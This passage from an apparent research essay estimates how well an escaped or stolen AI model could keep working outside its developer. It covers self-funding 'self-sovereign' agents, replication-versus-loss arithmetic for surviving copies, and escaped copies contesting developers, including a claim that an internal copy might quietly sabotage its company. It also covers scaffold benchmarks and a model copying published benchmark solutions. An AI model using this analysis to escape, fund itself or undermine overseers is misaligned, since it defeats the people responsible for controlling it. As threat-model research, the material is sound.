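A copy without a buyer would have to support itself. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, says this would involve earning money, acquiring computing resources, installing and maintaining copies, and adapting to obstacles. It reported that models could do many of the individual steps but failed at long sequences of them. Those results came from models that are now old.

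Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, try to state what success would require. Their term refers to an AI system that keeps itself running without continuing human help. Most of today's agents are far from this, because a person pays for them and can stop them by switching off a program or cancelling an account. An agent could pay its own way if, over some period:

expected revenue ≥ model use + tools + computers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

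Some figures collected by Qu and colleagues suggest that an agent might be able to cover its own costs with very modest work. One developer reported that an agent had written more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. MiniMax, an AI company, reported that one of its models could run for about a dollar an hour. Running that model all week would cost about $168, leaving about $32 for everything else. However, the two figures come from different systems, and neither is independent evidence that an agent can make a profit.

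Better-paid work is harder. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test of agents on complete freelance projects such as architectural designs and 3D models, in which even a leading agent succeeded on only 2.5%. Suppose an agent is paid only when it succeeds. The smallest fee that covers its costs is then:

break-even fee = cost of one attempt ÷ success rate

At a success rate of 2.5%, each fee has to cover the cost of 40 attempts, compared with only two at 50%. Raising the success rate that much would therefore make paid work 20 times cheaper to complete, even if processors cost the same. This is one of the better reasons to think that newer models could more easily replace what they lost. However, the calculation assumes that clients keep offering work, and few would hire a freelancer after 39 failed attempts.

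Self-funding does not make an agent hard to stop if it runs in only one place. Its host can shut it down whatever it has in the bank. Qu and colleagues argue that a group of copies could survive if new ones started faster than others disappeared:

rate of starting new copies > rate of losing them

If 100 copies started 20 new ones in a week and lost 15, there would be 105. If they lost 25, there would be 95, and the group would eventually die out if that continued. Both rates also depend on what defenders do and how much money the copies earn. A larger group might attract more attention, and copies doing the same kind of work would compete for customers. Many might be lost at once if they relied on the same company.

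Qu and colleagues think such agents are possible in the near term. They argue that an agent does not need to be good at everything, because one profitable line of work may be enough, and that companies and governments could make these agents rarer without eliminating them. But they acknowledge that nobody has shown agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions, and that small errors accumulate over long tasks. Agents that revise their own methods can also get worse at things they used to do well.

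Qu and colleagues' argument is about survival, which is easier than working as well as before. An agent that once repaired a payments system and now writes blog posts to pay for its computing would still be running, but it would have lost most of its usefulness. They also mainly discuss agents that someone releases on purpose. An agent that left its firm without a developer's help might lack the scaffold or starting money that a developer would provide.

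### Time, money and trust while others resist

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably increase indefinitely. But they distinguish capability from power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment, and they think people can stop a capable system from gaining dangerous amounts of power. On this view, an agent might know how to rebuild its surroundings but be unable to do so because nobody will give it what it needs.

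Using a new technology well can take much longer than acquiring it. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how people worked, which took almost 40 years. Someone setting up a new operation around a copied model would have no existing operation to redesign, but might still need trial and error to learn how to organise the work. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so an AI may have to learn it separately in each organisation.

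Trust also takes time, partly because good results in one setting can be misleading. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the medical software company Epic that was supposed to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent skill came from the doctor. A sensible customer would want to know whether an unfamiliar agent's record had a similar explanation. One aim of METR's *Progress Report* (2025) was to better understand how test scores relate to real-world capabilities.

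AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several parts of this argument, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling it is enough without making its goals safe. Regulation and caution slow adoption by hospitals and banks, but a rogue agent could use its own abilities without their approval. It would need approval only to work for them or use their systems, so slow adoption would limit its income and access more than its skill.

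An escaped copy's opponents would have AI too. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect AI systems to be much more capable than people using AI, and a developer that lost a copy of its model would normally still have the original and far more computing power. Commenting on Xu and Shulman, Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, questioned how much this would help, because the copy inside the company might refuse to cooperate or quietly undermine the company's plans, and the company would have to obey laws that the escaped copy could ignore. He thought a smaller side can sometimes defeat a larger one, as the Spanish and Portuguese conquerors did in the 16th century, but that the company might be better able to call on a government's armed forces.

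Another commenter, Donald Hobson, objected to measuring the contest in resources. A small opponent might steal or sabotage what a larger one owns without ever becoming the richer of the two. If he is right, an agent could be dangerous while its retained share on ordinary work was still low. Defenders might also lose time working out whom they were fighting. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Identifying the attacker turned out to be a key need in shaping the international response.

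### Faster recovery with each new model

If this view is right, an agent would get worse when it left its firm and then recover quickly. Its performance should recover first on tasks that depend on general skill, such as programming. It may not recover at all on tasks that depend on the old firm's private facts, but the agent should be able to do similar work at another firm once it has read the documents there and learned from a few mistakes. Recovery should be quickest where a company or government supplies the processors, money and staff, and slowest for a copy that has to obtain them through its own work.

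This view differs most from the opposing one in predicting that better models should recover faster after leaving a firm. Suppose one model needs 30 days outside to get back to 90% of its performance inside the firm. With the same money and equipment, its successor might need 10 days and the next model 3. The share of performance retained on the first day outside might not rise, because a better model would also do more inside the firm.

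Comparing several generations of models in this way would also help show what caused the delay. If each generation recovered faster than the last, the earlier models probably lacked skill. If recovery still took 30 days, the cause was more likely something a better model cannot speed up, such as a bank's identity checks or a customer who wants to see a month of good work before paying for more.

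## How much the scaffold adds when the model stays the same

The scaffold is the easiest part of an agent's setting to test, because researchers can rerun the same tasks with the same model in a different scaffold. The agent's success rate should change a lot if much of its effectiveness comes from the scaffold, and little if one scaffold is a good substitute for another. Studies from 2026 have found both large and small changes.

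Most of these experiments move a model from one working scaffold to another, much as the stock analysts moved between banks, and only a few remove the scaffold.

### How to compare two scaffolds

Most of the comparisons use programming problems from real software projects. In SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of 500 problems, the agent gets a description of a fault and a copy of the code, and the researchers run tests on its fix. They run the same model in two scaffolds and compare the success rates. They usually give the difference in percentage points, so a rise from 50% to 55% is 5 points.

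It isn't obvious what a fair comparison of scaffolds should keep equal. GitHub compared its Copilot scaffold with the model developers' own, giving both sides the same model, task, context window, reasoning effort and selection of tools. But tools are part of a scaffold, so making them equal could remove some of the difference between scaffolds. Other researchers run each scaffold as its makers ship it, which is closer to what someone would get by downloading one.

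The same agent doesn't solve the same tasks on every run, because its model generates text partly at random and one different word early on can lead to a different fix. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites an earlier study in which ten runs of the same agent on SWE-bench Verified gave scores up to 6 points apart. A 4-point gap between two scaffolds that each ran once may therefore be due to chance.

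Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds and also repeated runs with nothing changed. On 45 hard tasks, repeating a run typically changed the outcome of 13% of the tasks, from solved to failed or the reverse. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, while changing the model changed 26%. A single run can therefore be misleading. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's first run on a larger set of tasks, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In its second, one scaffold trailed another by 3.4 points, which would have passed a standard test of statistical significance. Over both runs together, the gap was 1.8 points and no longer passed.

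A study with few tasks can miss a difference of several points because its confidence interval, the range of true differences that fit the data reasonably well, is wide. Liu and Han calculate that an experiment on 45 tasks would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, it would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five.

### Large differences between scaffolds

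*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among similarly capable models. One example is Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems. The model solved 45.9% of them in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, a coding agent sold by the model's developer, Anthropic. If Claude Code is the original setting, the retained share in the standard scaffold is 45.9/55.4, or 83%.

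However, the figures come from a leaderboard that compiles results, and the two runs may have differed in more than the scaffold. Future AGI (2026), a vendor's blog, attributes the lower score to a run by Scale AI using a scaffold called SWE-agent. The Claude Code runs it cites were by a different company, Augment Code.

The tasks also had faults, and *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the 731 public ones. During that work, a leading model copied published solutions from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When it could no longer reach the site, it solved only 237 of those 351. A scaffold with better web tools could have raised a score in this way without making the model any better at programming.

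The gaps between scaffolds are wider on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which runs many models and scaffolds on the same tests. Zhang and colleagues report its results on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent, which is built for programming, but only 34% in a generalist scaffold meant for many kinds of work. GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12%, and the older o4-mini lost nearly 48 points. Sonnet's retained share was therefore 50%, and GPT-5's was 26%. Repeated runs usually differ by far less than this.

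Zhang and colleagues also ran their own experiment, testing three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks, twice each. The barest scaffold didn't compress the conversation, retry failed tool calls or check the model's work. The fullest did all three and could also return to an earlier point when something went wrong. Going from the barest to the fullest raised the success rate by 8.5 to 13 points, depending on the model. Within each scaffold, the best and worst models were only 2.5 to 5 points apart.

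The variance (the average squared distance from the mean) between scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance between models. But the study used three models with similar scores, which keeps the variance between models small, and one deliberately poor scaffold, which makes the variance between scaffolds large. Without the poor scaffold, the study's figures give a ratio of about 3.3.

Several other studies have found big effects. *Pairing Matters* (2026) compares 18 combinations of model and scaffold and reports differences of up to 44 points for the same model. In *When Agents Fail* (2026), the model MiniMax scored 18 points higher in one scaffold than in another on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The effect also appears outside programming. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of GAIA, a test of general assistant work, in which the same model's score varied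 by up to 28 points across three scaffolds.

### Small differences between scaffolds

After repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues used the 642 remaining tasks to test three scaffolds with three open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The simplest scaffold, mini-SWE-agent, gives the model a single tool for running commands and stops any command that runs longer than 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

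| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Dan and colleagues then worked out how much of the variation in success was due to each factor. Differences between tasks accounted for 32%, differences between models for 2.7%, and differences between scaffolds for 0.3%. Most of the rest was variation from one run to the next.

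The 0.3% understates the scaffold's importance because variance is measured in squared units. In points, a typical scaffold's average was about 1.3 away from the overall average, and a typical model's was almost 4 away. So the choice of model mattered about three times as much as the choice of scaffold, rather than nine times.

High scores also limit how much a better scaffold can add, since an agent that already solves 97% of the tasks can gain at most 3 points. Inkling, the weakest of the three models, had more room to improve. Its score in Pi was 92% of its score in OpenCode across all 642 tasks, but only 66% on the 51 hardest, where it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. But GLM-5.3 solved 43 or 44 of the hard tasks in every scaffold, which left seven or eight unsolved, so high scores can't be the only reason its results varied so little.

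In *Harness or Model?*, Arjmandi (2026) avoided both high scores and tasks that the models might have seen in training. The tasks were faults from a German company's private code and contest problems published after the models' known training dates. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each attempted 80 of them twice in their own developer's scaffold and twice in deepagents, a scaffold that works with models from many developers. Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% in Anthropic's scaffold and 50.0% in deepagents. GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's scaffold and 54.4% in deepagents. The retained shares for a move to deepagents were about 102% for Opus 4.8 and 98% for GPT-5.5.

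The difference was 1.25 points in each case, but the confidence intervals were wide. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic's scaffold could have been anywhere from 10 points worse to 7.5 points better. The results also differed by type of task. Opus 4.8 did worse in Anthropic's scaffold on the company's own code, solving 37.7% compared with 46.7% in deepagents, but better on the contest problems, solving 84.2% compared with 60.5%. Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the results, and there were only 19 contest problems, so the pattern needs another test. If it holds up, an agent could leave its scaffold with an average retained share near 100% and still be much worse at one kind of work.

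In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro. The same model's success rates differed by 0 to 8 points between scaffolds. Fifty tasks were too few to establish most of these differences or rule them out.

Liu and Han provide the best evidence that the differences are usually small. Besides the 45 hard tasks, they used a set of 445 easier ones, on which they compared three pairs of scaffolds for each of four models. In eight of the twelve comparisons, they could rule out a difference of more than 5 points with reasonable confidence. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent were 0.2 points apart, even though Claude Code sends the model about twenty times as much standing text at every step.

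The few results on office work are similar. Liu and Han ran DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 400 spreadsheet-editing tasks and ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between any two scaffolds. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, compares OpenCode, OpenHands and goose, the public agent that Stripe adapted. Graders marked the output against a list of criteria, and the average score of Claude Opus 4.6 varied by 0.3 across the three scaffolds, which *BankerToolBench* describes as very small. These tasks come with the files the agent needs, so they don't show what would happen to an agent whose scaffold had connected it to a real bank's internal systems.

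### Broken connections and poor fits

One possible explanation for the conflicting results is that a bad scaffold can severely limit a model, while most adequate scaffolds perform about equally well. Liu and Han cite an example from *Claw-SWE-Bench*, where one scaffold scored 19.1% with minimal code connecting it to the test and 73.4% with the full connecting code. The first score alone might have led someone to conclude that the scaffold was ineffective.

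Another example is the limit on how much a model can write in one response. In Liu and Han's experiment, the model Qwen3.8-27B often reached this limit. Claude Code then prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't, so 34 of OpenCode's attempts ended there, and 33 of them failed. With this model, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds. When Liu and Han raised the limit and repeated the affected tasks, successful attempts rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. The increase could be due to chance, but it is what we would expect if cut-off responses caused much of the gap.

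A small context window can hurt performance in a similar way. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) describes an experiment by Sydney Lewis that kept the model and tasks the same and deliberately used a small context window. Better context management raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169. It might have made much less difference with a larger window.

These examples suggest that many of the largest losses come from particular faults that someone could find and fix. The generalist scaffold on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard may have had such faults, though the scores alone don't show it. An agent's low score on its first day outside its firm could therefore be a poor guide to its score a week later.

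But which scaffolds are adequate depends on the model. OpenCode did badly with Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) compares seven scaffolds, and one of them, nanobot, was 10.3 points behind the best with one model and only 2.1 behind with another. In *When Agents Fail*, the two best scaffolds had average scores 1.3 points apart across four models, although the choice of scaffold changed MiniMax's score by 18 points. Someone who obtained a model's weights might therefore have to try several scaffolds before finding a good one.

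Training can also make a model dependent on one scaffold. Liu and Han cite a study in which models given extra training on records from one scaffold scored as much as 29 points lower in another, while the scores of models without this training varied far less. The large commercial models seem to depend less on their developers' scaffolds, at least in Arjmandi's results.

### Whether stronger models need less help

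Another explanation is that stronger models need less from their scaffolds. A scaffold often makes up for a particular weakness in the model. Anthropic's post about building applications over long runs describes a problem in Claude Sonnet 4.5 it calls "context anxiety". Compaction alone wasn't enough to keep the model working well on long tasks, so the scaffold also had to reset the model's context. The resets made each run slower and more complicated, and a model without the problem wouldn't need them. Developers can also train planning, tool use and error recovery into the weights, as Guo and colleagues describe. The model would then do that part of the scaffold's work wherever it was used.

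The clearest evidence comes from *LongHarness Bench* (2026), which tests reasoning over long texts. It compares each model's direct answers, without a scaffold, with its results in several scaffolds.

| Model | No scaffold | Best scaffold | Retained share without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 38.5% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 9.5% | 42.5% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 60% | 68% | 88% |

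Without a scaffold, the strongest model kept most of its performance and the weakest kept none. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, since GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash started at about the same level but GLM gained more than twice as much from its scaffold. Choosing each model's best scaffold after seeing the results makes every gain look a little larger than it would be in practice. A scaffold could also lower accuracy. On one kind of task, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 44% correctly by itself and none in OpenCode.

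*Beyond the Model* (2026) compares mini-SWE-agent with more complex scaffolds on programming tasks. The more complex scaffolds raised weaker models' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.6 and 13.6 points, and generally helped stronger models less. The gains shrank steadily across a series of Qwen models but not across a series of DeepSeek models. Dan and colleagues' results fit the general trend, because Inkling was the weakest model they tested and the most sensitive to its scaffold.

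Liu and Han's results fit it less neatly. On the larger set, the best and worst scaffolds were about 5 points apart for their weakest model, 9 for a stronger one, and 2 for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest. Opus 5.5 was also near the maximum score, so it could not have varied much. It solved 95.1% of the tasks in Claude Code and 93.1% in mini-SWE-agent, a retained share of 98%. But as with the surgeons, a small drop in the success rate meant a large rise in failures, from 4.9% to 6.9% of the tasks, or about 40%. On the 45 hard tasks, where Opus 5.5 had more room to vary, it still solved between 36 and 38 in every scaffold, although a set that small could hide a real difference.

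Liu and Han ran a more direct test with Opus 5, a slightly older model, by changing the version of Claude Code it used. In separate tests, they removed the tools for editing files, removed the ability to run commands, and went back to a version from a year earlier. Each time, the number of hard tasks Opus 5 solved changed by at most one. This is probably partly because the tools overlap, since an agent that can run commands can also use them to edit files.

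Zhang and colleagues argue that scaffolds will remain important as models improve. A model receives only what the scaffold puts in its context, they say, so even a more capable model can't correct an error that the scaffold leaves out. They add that scaffolds have become more elaborate as models have improved. The first argument holds when the model has no other way to get the missing information, but a capable model with a command line can often get it by rerunning a test or rereading a file. The growth of scaffolds is weaker evidence, because new features don't necessarily raise success. Liu and Han cite a study in which 35 successive releases of one scaffold brought no significant improvement for the same model but nearly doubled the amount of text it processed.

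Tomasz Tunguz, a technology investor, reports that in a test by the company Endor Labs, GPT-5.5 produced working code 61.5% of the time in OpenAI's own Codex and 87.2% of the time in Cursor, a competing product. If strong models depended heavily on their developers' scaffolds, GPT-5.5 should have done worse in Cursor. The table compares this result with the others for models in their developers' scaffolds.

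| Model | Developer's scaffold | Other scaffold | Retained share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 55.4% | 45.9% | 83% | Zhang and colleagues |
| Opus 4.7 | 87.2% | 91.1% | 104% | Tunguz |
| Opus 4.8 | 48.8% | 50.0% | 102% | Arjmandi |
| Opus 5.5 | 95.1% | 93.1% | 98% | Liu and Han |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.5% | 87.2% | 142% | Tunguz |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6% | 54.4% | 98% | Arjmandi |

The rows use different tasks and different alternative scaffolds, so they can't show a trend from one Claude model to the next. They suggest that strong models usually lose little performance when moved out of their developer's scaffold. The two GPT-5.5 rows also show how much the result depends on the comparison. If Codex were simply a poor scaffold for GPT-5.5, Arjmandi would probably have found a large gain from replacing it, but found none. Endor Labs' tasks or software versions may explain the difference.

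The evidence favours the idea that stronger models need less help from a scaffold, with exceptions. It is most convincing when weak models are compared with strong ones. Among the strongest models, scaffold effects are often too small to measure with the number of tasks researchers have used.

### Cost changes more than success

Scaffolds that solve about the same number of tasks can use very different amounts of computing. In Vats and Golev's experiment, the same model used up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task in one scaffold as in another. *Pairing Matters* reports 9- to 18-fold differences. Dan and colleagues found a smaller effect that depended on the model. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, while GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three scaffolds.

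The differences can be this large because an agent sends the model its conversation again at every step. If each step adds the same amount of text and nothing shortens the conversation, the total is:

input tokens = steps × standing text + text added per step × steps × (steps − 1) ÷ 2

A scaffold with shorter standing text (its instructions and tool descriptions) can still use more tokens overall if the model takes more steps. Liu and Han measured the standing text at 16,600 tokens in Claude Code and 800 in mini-SWE-agent. On the hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 104 steps in Claude Code and 141 in mini-SWE-agent. If every step added 1,000 tokens and the model reread all the earlier text each time, the totals would be about 7 million tokens for Claude Code and 10 million for mini-SWE-agent. In the actual experiment, mini-SWE-agent also used the most tokens with this model.

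Token counts exaggerate the difference in cost between scaffolds, because most of the text repeats what the model received at the previous step, and providers charge less for repeated text. The maker of GLM-5.3-Flash charges 29% of the full price for repeated text, and the maker of DeepSeek-V4-Flash charges about 3%. After accounting for these discounts, Liu and Han found that the most expensive scaffold cost under 10% more than the cheapest with Claude Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. GLM-5.3-Flash did not perform detectably better with the most expensive scaffold than with the cheapest.

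Cost also varied by scaffold on office work. In *BankerToolBench*, OpenHands cost $2.60 per run with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode cost $2.00. With GPT-5.2, OpenHands cost $2.32 and OpenCode cost $1.10. OpenHands did no better than OpenCode with either model.

Costs are also easy to measure wrongly. Arjmandi corrected an earlier version of the private-code study because its software counted some repeated text twice. In the corrected figures, each solved task cost 1.3 to 1.6 times as much in deepagents as in Anthropic's scaffold with Opus 4.8, and 1.2 times as much as in OpenAI's with GPT-5.5. The Opus 4.8 figures are still uncertain because 58 runs have no usage records. The true ratio could be from 0.7 to 2.3, depending on how the unrecorded spending was divided between the two scaffolds.

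A scaffold that triples the cost of each task may only annoy a firm, but it would matter more to a rogue copy that had to pay for its own computing. With GLM-5.3-Flash, each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 yuan in OpenCode, so the copy would have to charge about three times as much to break even in Claude Code. But anyone can download OpenCode, and the copy or its operator could find out which is cheaper by running the same few dozen tasks in both.

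## How outsiders, or the model itself, replace a missing scaffold

A rogue copy could download OpenCode only because other people had already written it. When no suitable scaffold exists, someone has to build the missing parts. The best-documented example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The foundation tests models in a deliberately plain scaffold, and several groups have since got much higher scores from the same models with fuller scaffolds.

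### Games without instructions

A model playing ARC-AGI-3 isn't told the rules or the goal and has to work them out by trying things. It sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and has a few possible actions, such as moving in four directions or clicking on a square. In *PRO-LONG*, Fox, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a new scaffold on these games. They describe one game in which "rewinding" creates a ghost that repeats the player's earlier path. To win, the player must plan routes so that ghosts hold switches open at the right moments. There are 25 public games with six to ten levels each, and ARC Prize uses a separate semi-private set for its official scores.

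The score for each level the agent completes depends on how many actions it needed:

level score = (actions a typical person needed ÷ actions the agent needed)², up to 115%

An agent that takes 40 actions where a person took 20 gets 25% for that level, because the ratio is squared, and later levels count for more. A low score can therefore result from taking extra actions as well as from failing, and OpenAI estimates that the average person who tested the public games scored 48%. Squaring also exaggerates the difference between scaffolds. If an agent finished every level in two scaffolds but needed twice as many actions in one of them, its retained share in that one could be as low as 25%.

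### Retained reasoning and compaction

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol played in ARC Prize's scaffold. Before each move, the model wrote private reasoning, which might include a guess that grey squares are walls. The scaffold passed the move to the game and discarded the reasoning. On the next call, the model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again.

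The record of its moves eventually disappeared too, because the scaffold deleted the oldest messages (rolling truncation) once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each board has 4,096 squares, so even at one character per square the history could hold only about 40 boards.

OpenAI ran the model again with two settings already used in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the private reasoning in the history, so the model can read on its 11th move what it concluded on its 10th. Compaction, which Codex also uses, summarises a long history instead of deleting its beginning. If the model discovers the walls on its 10th move, rolling truncation will have deleted the evidence by about the 50th. A summary can keep what the model learned for the rest of the game, though it may omit a detail that matters later.

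On the public games, the two settings together raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, while the model wrote about a sixth as much text. Its retained share in the plain scaffold was therefore 35%. With both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model had solved more than the first level in official runs.

OpenAI had a reason to look for a higher score, because its model had officially scored 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had just set a record of 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. But the explanation is plausible, because OpenAI trains its models with their reasoning retained and ARC Prize's scaffold removed it. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize whose 2017 essay argued that intelligence is always part of a broader system, told critics that a test could allow general settings available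 to every customer, but not scaffolds custom-made for the games.

ARC Prize now reports results from two scaffolds. The Standard one carries forward whatever notes the model keeps, and the Provider Adapter turns on the developer's memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores from both for a newer OpenAI model on the semi-private games, at several settings for how much the model reasons before acting.

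| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Retained share in Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 64% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 60% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 55% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 39% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 18% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 36% |

With the provider's memory features, Astra did almost equally well however much it reasoned. Without them, more reasoning usually helped a great deal, perhaps because the model could work out again what it hadn't written down. But reasoning was an expensive substitute for memory, since at maximum effort the Standard run cost about $26,000 and the Provider Adapter run about $17,000.

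Astra's best scores in the two scaffolds were 62.7% and 99.9%, so its retained share was 63%. GPT-5.6 Sol's was 35%, which fits the idea that stronger models need less help. But the two models played different sets of games, and Astra's higher score was already close to the maximum.

Astra also made up for some of the missing memory itself. In the Standard scaffold, it kept notes in a shorthand it invented for each game. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", listed in order the changes it would make to the lengths of some coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

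How easily an outsider could replace these features depends on who runs the model. OpenAI does not show customers the model's full private reasoning, so a customer can carry it over from one call to the next only by using OpenAI's service. Someone running the weights on their own computers could save everything the model writes. They could also compact the history by asking the model to summarize it when it became too long.

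### A complete log and a command line

Fox and colleagues' scaffold, PRO-LONG, gives a model a memory without special features from the model's developer. After every action, the software adds an entry to a text file, recording the action number, the level, the agent's plan, the action and the resulting board. It never summarises or deletes anything. The file can grow to 320,000 lines, far too many for the context window, so the agent searches it with commands or short programs, for example to find every action after which the score changed. The instructions to the model are only about 30 lines long.

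Fox and colleagues had the coding agents Codex and Claude Code play with and without the log, with up to 500 actions per game. The log raised the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 by 15.7 to 21 points. GPT-5.5 went from 24.0% to 41.2%, so its retained share without the log was 58%. The log made little difference in games where the current board shows most of what matters. It helped most in games such as m0r0, a maze in which the player moves two blocks at once. In that game, GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs with the log and averaged 34.2% without it. GPT-5.5 wrote its own simulation of the maze, without being told to, and used it to find routes of more than 50 moves.

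The agent got little out of the log unless it could program. When GPT-5.5 could only read files, it scored 23.1%. A search command raised that to 27.2%, Python to 38.3%, and tools for writing and editing files to 41.2%. An agent that had the whole log but couldn't search it did about as well as one with no log, though the comparison is not exact because the agent without a log could still use Python for other things.

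The log also let agents learn from earlier attempts. Agents played five games in a row of NetHack, a dungeon game in which death is permanent, and those using PRO-LONG kept their log from one game to the next. The log made only a modest difference in the first game. After five games, GPT-5.6's best score averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it. Kimi K3, running in mini-SWE-agent, averaged 11.3% with the log and 5.1% without it. An agent that left its firm without its logs would lose what it had recorded from earlier attempts, even if it had a perfect copy of the scaffold.

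### The Strands result

Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building agents, adopted the PRO-LONG design. Its *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level in the Strands scaffold. The official score in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) is 30.16%. Dividing the official score by Strands' 99.95% gives a retained share of 30% in ARC Prize's scaffold, but the two scores are not really comparable.

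The Strands run covered 25 games, the number in the public set, whereas ARC Prize's official scores come from the semi-private set. Anyone can study the public games while designing a scaffold, and a model released after them may have been trained on them. The post mentions no independent verification, and Strands was using the result to promote its toolkit. The post also doesn't give the number of attempts per game, which can affect the score a lot. In PRO-LONG, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% over separate runs, but it would have scored 60.1% if only the best of five runs on each game had counted.

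A large improvement is still likely. By the time of Opus 5's official run, models using ARC Prize's scaffold had solved only six of the 25 public games, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Fable 5 averaged 94.6% on the same 25 games when Fox and colleagues allowed it 2,000 actions per game, at a cost of about $1,500. Strands has published its code, so others can repeat the run.

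In these scaffolds, people supplied the loop, the log and the command line, and the models wrote many of the other tools. Strands Agents counted 734 scripts that Opus 5 wrote, or about 29 per game. When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the model began one maze game by writing a program to find routes. It then added separate programs to fight guards, predict their patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize points out that the people it tested had no such tools, so these scores measure the model and its tools combined.

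### The accidental release of Claude Code

Outsiders can also copy a scaffold that its maker meant to keep private. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally released a Claude Code update containing a file from which anyone could recover the source code. AkitaOnRails' *Claude Code's Source Code Leaked. Here's What We Found Inside* (2026) puts the code at 512,000 lines and quotes Anthropic's explanation, "human error in release packaging, not a security breach". Copies appeared on GitHub within hours. By 1 April, people had translated the code into Python and other languages, according to Engineer's Codex's *Diving into Claude Code's Source Code Leak*. In *Rewriting Project Claw Code*, instructkr, the developer of one rewrite, claims that 50,000 GitHub users had bookmarked it two hours after publication.

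Bookmarks do not measure whether a rewrite works as well as the original. The original may also have been less useful to copiers than its secrecy suggested, since Liu and Han found that Claude Code and the freely available mini-SWE-agent solved about the same share of programming tasks. The release exposed only the scaffold, so copiers still needed a model to run in it.

### Scaffolds designed by other models

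A model can also design the scaffold, either for itself or for a weaker model. In *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, January 2026), Claude Opus 4.5 built scaffolds for the smaller gpt-5-mini in programming, data science, mathematics and everyday digital tasks. Opus started with a minimal scaffold and about 20 practice tasks for each domain. It read records of what gpt-5-mini had done, looked for why it had failed, and proposed changes to the instructions, tools or memory. A further step kept only the changes that seemed useful beyond a single task.

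On some programming tasks, agents mistakenly recorded their edits in a way that left the submitted fix empty. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by more than two percentage points.

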